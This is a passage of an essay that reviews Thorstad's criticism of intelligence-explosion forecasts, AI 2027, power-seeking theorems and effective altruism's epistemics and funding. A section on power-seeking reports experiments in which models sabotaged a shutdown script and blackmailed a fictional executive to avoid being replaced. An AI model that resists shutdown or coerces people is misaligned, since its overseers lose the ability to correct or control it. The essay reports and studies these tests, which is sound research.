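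Bostrom models intelligence as growing at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He cites the history of computing, saying that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort rose 18-fold and that hardware capacity is not intelligence. He accepts that bigger data sets and better hardware would help AI, but sees no reason to expect the gains to last through many rounds of self-improvement.

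This is a convincing reply to Chalmers and Bostrom, but it is weaker against later arguments about a software-driven explosion, in which AI improves the algorithms of its successors without waiting for new chips. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles the research it can do. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long. If the first takes six months, ten doublings would take about 23 months. If each doubling instead requires 2.5 times as much research as the last, ten would take nearly 17 years. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, and how quickly they do so determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Thorstad notes that some defenders build diminishing returns into their models, but he treats this as a concession when it is their answer to his objection.

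Nobody has measured this well. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a chance of about 60 percent that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, but only a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether research labour can replace computing power, and found that it can in one model but hardly at all in another. Eli Lifland, who worked on the AI 2027 forecast, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that a fast explosion would probably come from better "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. He added that almost nobody has publicly studied how quickly AI acquires it. Thorstad can fairly point to this large gap in the case for an explosion.

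### The evidence of 2026

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since supplied a candidate called the "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland and his interviewer said on AXRP that it had risen from roughly 2 hours to 14 in a year. The ability to complete long tasks is not the same as high intelligence, but this growth is clearly faster than linear, and it weakens Thorstad's fifth reason.

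A second METR study, based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, bears directly on acceleration. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's models had improved on a combined set of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed. It also concluded that growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

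Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. On that basis, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone, with no human researchers, than employ the world's best human team without AI.

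This is consistent with either an early intelligence explosion or a single jump to a faster pace. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too, because one year of acceleration does not show that it will continue through many more rounds. A 1.7-fold gain is also well below the tenfold limit in his bottleneck example. Still, AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, so he can no longer describe self-improvement as only a future possibility.

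Some well-informed people expect a longer wait. In a debate that Patel (2026) introduced in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an explosion in AI progress before 2029 would produce AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that their difference was not huge and that society needs a serious plan either way.

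These forecasts are also for something weaker than the singularity Thorstad describes. Lifland counts an AI as superintelligent if its lead over the best person is at least twice the best person's lead over the median person. Thorstad told Haimes that people now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, without accelerating growth or machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than us, and that they use the word "weak" to retreat from their earlier claims. He is right that this is a different hypothesis, but the forecasters do predict acceleration, and AI that outperformed every expert would matter enormously even if it never became a thousand times more intelligent than a person. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about speed and scale. Thorstad's paper is about speed and scale, and the evidence from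 2026 counts against him more on speed than on scale.

### Danger without a singularity

Some people argue that AI could be dangerous even without a singularity. Thorstad accepts that this is a separate argument and commends them for making it, but thinks it has three problems. Slower progress gives rivals and governments more time to react, so a single system is less likely to rule the world. Less powerful systems are less able to cause a catastrophe. And if the danger is far off, today's safety research may not apply to the AI that eventually poses it, and later generations will be richer and better informed.

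The third difficulty is now much weaker. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Even someone who doubts that figure can think research on current models is relevant. The other two difficulties still matter. Lifland himself said on AXRP that slower takeoffs seem less pressing because people can do something about them later. His estimate of the time from automated coding to superintelligence is wide, with a median of two years and a one in five chance of ten years or more.

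The economist Noah Smith, by contrast, has come to think that the argument about intelligence explosions may be the wrong frame for AI safety (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

### What a power-seeking theorem proves

With or without a singularity, anyone making the argument has to explain why AI would seek power. Many writers appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

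An agent might be able to switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten states is equally likely to be the most rewarding, staying on is the best choice nine times out of ten. The theorem extends this idea to more complicated settings. If one choice keeps open all the options that another does, or equivalents of them, plus others, the first choice is optimal for most possible reward functions.

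In "What power-seeking theorems do not show", Thorstad argues that these theorems fall well short of showing that AI will disempower humanity. In Turner's theorem, "power" means having options, and an agent can keep its options open without taking away anyone else's. The theorem covers most possible reward functions, but developers don't pick reward functions at random. It also describes optimal agents, while trained models behave in whatever ways their training happened to produce. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to many non-optimal agents, but Turner has written that he sometimes fantasises about retracting the original paper, in case it misleads people about real systems.

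Direct tests now provide better evidence than theorems do that a trained model can resist being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that a shutdown was coming. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Anthropic put models in a fictional company, where they read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of trials. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave few other options, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use.

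The tests do not show whether more capable models would try to take control from everyone. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed in their debate about how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem, in Patel's words, "pretty nice". Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The theorems matter less than they did, but Thorstad's central complaint, that a preference for staying switched on is not a plan to disempower humanity, also applies to the experiments.

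### The AI 2027 forecasts

Thorstad's recent posts discuss *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that made the idea of an early intelligence explosion famous. The scenario describes a company that automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year. In one ending, misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Thorstad told Haimes that he was disheartened by it. He thought serious people had packaged a compelling story for readers who would mostly see it on Twitter, when much of the research behind it had not been done or was not good enough.

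The forecast has two main methods. One extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI can do all coding. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", estimates when AI will master a set of research tasks, then adds time for each ability it would still lack. Thorstad examines the second method in Part 20 of his series. A critic in *comments on ai 2027* objects that such forecasts have a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. Someone replying in the same discussion accepts the warning, but says it was usually clearer that solving earlier benchmarks would leave AI nowhere near superhuman coding.

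The first method has a weakness that its designers admit. If each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, the horizon can become infinite within a few years. Lifland gave this faster-than-exponential growth a 45 percent probability in the original model and about 90 percent in a later one. His main argument is that the horizon must become infinite eventually because AI will beat people at tasks of every length, but this doesn't show when that will happen. He told AXRP that he set the rate largely from his intuitions about how much harder some tasks are than others, and gave only a little weight to past data. This supports Thorstad's complaint, since the forecast date depends heavily on a rate that nobody has measured.

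Lifland also said that two outside critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, had found real problems in the model, and that his team changed it in response. He rejected titotal's broader view that this kind of forecasting has little value. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were saying that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

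The predictions in AI 2027 have done fairly well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and they raised this to about 75 percent in July. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. The forecasters' dates have moved in both directions. At publication, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2028 at publication and about 2030 by early 2026. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

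According to that update, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario, even though benchmark progress was behind it in July. Both can be true, because benchmarks measure how far the models have come, while the speed-up is how much they now add to the pace of progress. But the five-month lead depends on METR's guess that AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed. If the share is half, AI is speeding up progress by about 1.5 times, not 1.7.

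## Criticism of effective altruist practice, and the blog's influence

Most readers can't check a model of AI timelines themselves, so they have to decide whose judgement to trust. Thorstad thinks effective altruists often trust the wrong people. In *Epistemics (Part 1)* (2023), he began a series on the movement's "epistemics", its members' term for the habits and institutions that shape what they believe.

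### Deference, peer review and evidence

Anyone can post on the EA Forum, but Thorstad complains that members give far more credence to a few celebrities than to everyone else. One of his examples is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks humanity has probably already lost its struggle with AI. Thorstad says Yudkowsky has repeatedly made bold predictions that turned out wrong. He worries that when members defer to such figures, mistaken claims go unchallenged and people start citing their opinions as if they were evidence.

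Thorstad recommends that effective altruists use more peer review. Much of the movement's central work appears in blog posts, podcasts and foundation reports, often by young writers without doctorates. When a foundation commissions outside reviews, the reviewers can't reject the report or insist on changes. Thorstad says a blog post takes him about four hours and a paper about four months, and that readers should trust the paper more. He also cites a study of four leading economics journals, in which the papers that referees liked best later received the most citations.

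Citations measure influence rather than truth, though, and AI can change before a journal publishes a paper about it. Criticism outside journals can also be effective, as titotal's was with the AI 2027 model, although the scenario was already famous by then. Thorstad's standard also limits which arguments he answers. He told a reader that he mainly chooses ones that have appeared in top journals and conferences or have well-known academic defenders. This helps explain why he has written a lot about Chalmers and Bostrom and less about newer work on a software-driven intelligence explosion.

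Two parts of the series deal with cost-effectiveness analysis, which Thorstad thinks is valuable and in decline within the movement. A reader of his 2024 update agreed, saying they had seen no new numerical comparison between longtermist projects and the best health charities since Thorstad's paper on moral mathematics. In the discussion Mathers started, the commenter JWS asked longtermist organisations to publish their models, including their estimates of how long the time of perils will last and how much their work lowers the risk. Another commenter pointed to a survey of such models by the research group Rethink Priorities.

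Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate shows why effective altruists should publish such figures. Because the two wrote down their assumptions, Thorstad could find the one he thought was wrong and work out how much it mattered. The best argument against publishing is that a number built from guesses looks more certain than it is, and Thorstad himself worries that effective altruists overuse probabilities.

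In the sixth part of *Epistemics* (2023), Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. His first example is Yudkowsky's claim that Japan's central bank cost the country trillions of dollars by keeping money too tight before 2013. Yudkowsky took the growth that followed a change of policy as confirmation. The writer Matthew Barnett looked at the official data and saw no clear change in the trend. Scott Sumner, the economics blogger Yudkowsky relied on, agreed that the new policy had helped but thought "trillions of dollars" was excessive. Thorstad's second example is the economist Robin Hanson, who gives substantial weight to the possibility that some UFOs are real devices built by secret groups on Earth or elsewhere. Thorstad complains that Hanson dismisses ordinary human error as an explanation almost without argument.

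These are fair criticisms of Yudkowsky and Hanson, but neither claim is part of the case for effective altruism. Thorstad asks readers to apply the same test to high existential risk, the time of perils and very rapid growth in AI. Readers first have to agree on which claims are extraordinary, and the answer changes with the evidence. The claim that AI might soon do the work of the best researchers seemed extraordinary in 2023 and seems much less so now, while the claim that humanity will have a billion years of near-perfect safety is still very strong.

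*Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* gives the opposite view, from an insider who works at the research organisation Forethought. The writer used to wonder whether anyone had properly vetted the movement's main ideas, but became more impressed with its leaders after getting to know them. This testimony is useful, but Thorstad would expect it from someone who had come to trust the insiders.

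### Forecasters against experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people who disagree about existential risks could persuade each other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months in 2022. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

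In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute reported that the typical expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, while the typical superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20 and 9 percent. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, at 3 percent against 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group had changed the other's views much.

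These results favour Thorstad over Ord. Even the experts' 6 percent is well below Ord's one in six for this century, although Ord also counts disasters that people survive. But the superforecasters are much closer to the experts than to Thorstad. Their figure for AI is about 19,000 times his estimate of 1 in 5 million for Carlsmith's scenario, which covers a shorter period and one kind of catastrophe. Such ratios may mean little when the numbers are so small. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, warned in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that nobody knows how best to elicit very low probabilities.

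The tournament also poses a problem for Thorstad's advice about expertise. If readers should defer to specialists, they should lean towards the higher estimates. He could answer that people who study existential risk often chose the field because they were already worried, but that would also be a reason to distrust specialists as peer reviewers.

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. According to the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had on average given a 9.7 percent probability to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

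This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' views on how fast AI will advance. It is weaker evidence about extinction, since someone can underestimate what AI will do and still be right that it won't kill everyone. In a later study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most, which is more likely to help than more argument about 2100.

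### Billionaires and their money

Thorstad also thinks money distorts what the movement believes. Effective altruists have offered $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium and $1.5 million for short arguments about the risks of AI. He argues that such sums buy prestige for ideas that scholars would otherwise take less seriously. They also draw researchers towards the topics and opinions that donors like, even when donors don't intend to buy agreement. But governments also use money to steer research, and effective altruist donors have funded some of Thorstad's own criticism.

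In "Billionaire philanthropy", Thorstad asks how much influence rich donors should have in a democracy. Suppose an American who pays tax at 37 percent gives $10 million to charity and deducts all of it. The government loses $3.7 million in revenue, but the donor alone chooses the cause. Defenders of philanthropy can reply that voters tend to neglect foreigners, animals and future people, and that private donors can try ideas that no government would risk. These arguments work well for malaria nets, which few people object to and whose benefits researchers can measure, but they are less convincing when donors fund efforts to change laws that bind everyone.

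He then discusses donors' motives. These matter more when nobody can measure the results, because a donor who mainly wants admiration has little reason to notice that a project has failed. They may seem not to matter when a donation saves a child's life, since the child benefits equally whether the donor is vain or humble.

The source of a donor's wealth became a pressing question in November 2022, a month before the blog began, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. He had been one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Professional investors had missed the fraud too, which is a better excuse for the charities that took his money than for the movement's leaders, who held him up as an example.

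Other posts cover extravagant spending and "patient philanthropy", in which donors invest their money to give more later. In the latest part, Thorstad discusses how much discretion donors should have over their gifts. Strict limits would make donors more accountable but could also stop the unusual giving that made effective altruism possible.

### The costs of preventing extinction

In his series "Harms", Thorstad argues that work on existential risk does harm that its supporters should take into account. He has written about distraction from other urgent problems, surveillance, slower technological progress and inequality. A longtermist can accept all four harms and still think them trivial compared with the survival of 10^52 future people, so the series depends on his earlier argument that the benefits of this work are much smaller than longtermists claim.

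Suppose a safety rule delays by one year a medical technology that would save a million lives annually. The delay loses a million lives. A $1 billion grant that lowers this century's existential risk by one in 100,000 gains 500,000 lives if the risk stays at 20 percent per century, but 410 million if the risk falls to one in 10,000 after five centuries.

Supporters of this work also have replies that don't rely on the far future. Concern about extinction need not crowd out concern about present harms, since some measures, such as testing AI systems before release, help with both. Much work against pandemics, including better vaccines and protective equipment, involves no surveillance of individuals. Slower progress can be justified if the technology is dangerous to people alive today. Money spent on the far future increases inequality only if it would otherwise have gone to the poor. That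 assumption is reasonable for donations within effective altruism but doubtful for most other spending.

### Belonging and race science

The "Belonging" series is about who feels welcome in the movement. Three of its four posts discuss an email from the 1990s in which Bostrom used a racial slur and wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023 with an apology, but many readers thought the apology did not clearly reject the claim about intelligence. The fourth post discusses a February 2023 report in TIME magazine in which women described sexual harassment and abuse in and around the movement. Such reports can't show whether harassment is more common there than elsewhere. But in a small community where people often work, live and date together, a woman who complains may risk both her job and her friends. Thorstad was glad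 that he had no reason to add to the series in 2024.

The "Human biodiversity" series is named after the term that some supporters of race science prefer for it. Thorstad argues that promoting these ideas, or treating them as an ordinary subject for debate, does harm, and he wants effective altruism and neighbouring communities to stop giving them a platform. He accepts that the ideas have less influence in many parts of effective altruism than among rationalists, members of an overlapping online community devoted to better reasoning.

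Much of his evidence comes from Manifest, a yearly forecasting conference in California. In a forum comment, Thorstad listed speakers he objected to at every conference from 2023 to 2026, some of whom had returned several times. In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, an attendee counted eight people connected with eugenics or human biodiversity among the special guests of Manifest and a sister event. In *Why so many racists at Manifest*, a professional forecaster said they would have been keen to attend but stayed away because of such guests.

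Defenders point out that Manifest is not an effective altruist event, and argue that forecasters should be free to hear unpopular views. One forum member, who sees no evidence of significant genetic differences in intelligence between races, thought silence could keep others from learning this, but doubted that a forum for doing good was the right place to debate it. The forecaster's decision shows that an open invitation can also exclude people. Austin Chen, an organiser of Manifest who had also arranged the grant for Thorstad's blog, conceded the choice of speakers had probably attracted some people who wanted to argue about race.

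Thorstad's post about the blogger Scott Alexander drew the strongest objections. One reader called it unfair and unethical because it opened with a private email that someone had allegedly leaked. Thorstad replied that the email was only one of his sources and that he had labelled it as alleged. Alexander had also declined his request for comment, and Thorstad had promised to correct any error and apologise. But Alexander's refusal to comment doesn't prove the email is authentic, and readers can't tell how much weight it deserves without its context.

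In the LessWrong discussion of *Human biodiversity (Part 4)*, one commenter accused Thorstad of quoting out of context and always assuming the worst, while another found the post biased but relatively well sourced. Elsewhere, readers said that he had taken an old and largely joking post too seriously. The reader who complained about the email also thought the episode damaged Thorstad's credibility on other subjects. Someone answered that his arguments about longtermism are simple enough for readers to check for themselves.

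### Influence

Effective altruists read Thorstad's work. By March 2026 he had counted at least 115 posts on the EA Forum that discussed it. One reader described the blog as reliably the best criticism of the movement and said it had changed their mind on a handful of issues. Another forum member, replying to JWS in *JWS's Shortform*, called Thorstad's contributions very valuable whether or not his views turn out to be right. A critic of Manifest, commenting on *Austin Chen on winning and SBF*, referred readers to Thorstad for the case against debating race science. His articles in *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* give him standing that few other critics of the movement have. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also pays for research that questions its own priorities.

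Yet when Mathers asked in May 2025 whether any leading organisation or longtermist had formally answered Thorstad, he got mixed replies. Greenblatt pointed to Shulman's response to one of the objections, and others cited earlier papers by Greaves and MacAskill and by Tarsney. JWS knew of no later major longtermist publication that answered Thorstad's work. Mathers thought there was little point in inviting serious criticism if people then mostly ignored it.

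Trammell first explained the scarcity of replies by saying that others had refuted every important argument before Thorstad made it, so experts saw nothing new and newcomers assumed that nobody had an answer. He later conceded that some of the arguments were new, but said that by then the few people who had worked on the case for longtermism had moved on, mainly because rapid progress in AI had convinced them that philosophy about AI was more valuable. JWS put more weight on the collapse of FTX and the hostile public reaction to longtermism in 2022, and noted that only three of the forum's top 20 posts on longtermism were from the previous three years.

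These explanations are compatible, and Trammell's second one is more convincing than his first. Greaves and MacAskill's earlier defence may answer "The scope of longtermism", but it doesn't correct the estimates that Thorstad criticised in *Ethics*. Thorstad has also left some objections unanswered. Six months earlier, Trammell had emailed him one about the time of perils and heard only that Thorstad was too busy to consider it.

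Thorstad himself is more generous about how the movement treats critics. In *Getting it right (Part 4)*, he argues that groups reason best when their members disagree openly, and praises effective altruists for paying people to disagree with them. The EA Forum ran a $120,000 contest for criticism in 2022, and the funder then called Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in 2023 for essays that challenged its views on AI. He admits he does less than half as much to encourage criticism of his own views. But he has also noted that Open Philanthropy did not always act on academics' unfavourable reviews of its reports.

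Other critics ask for a more basic change. The philosopher Alice Crary, whose work Thorstad discusses on the blog, thinks the movement's impartial, calculating approach to ethics is itself a mistake. Effective altruists who like that approach can dismiss her objection without checking any estimates, whereas Thorstad's objections require them to check. They can then respond to him by lowering a few numbers and otherwise continuing as before.

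No organisation appears to have said publicly that it changed course because of Thorstad. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had turned almost entirely to AI by the time Mathers asked his question, and Manifest kept inviting speakers Thorstad had criticised.
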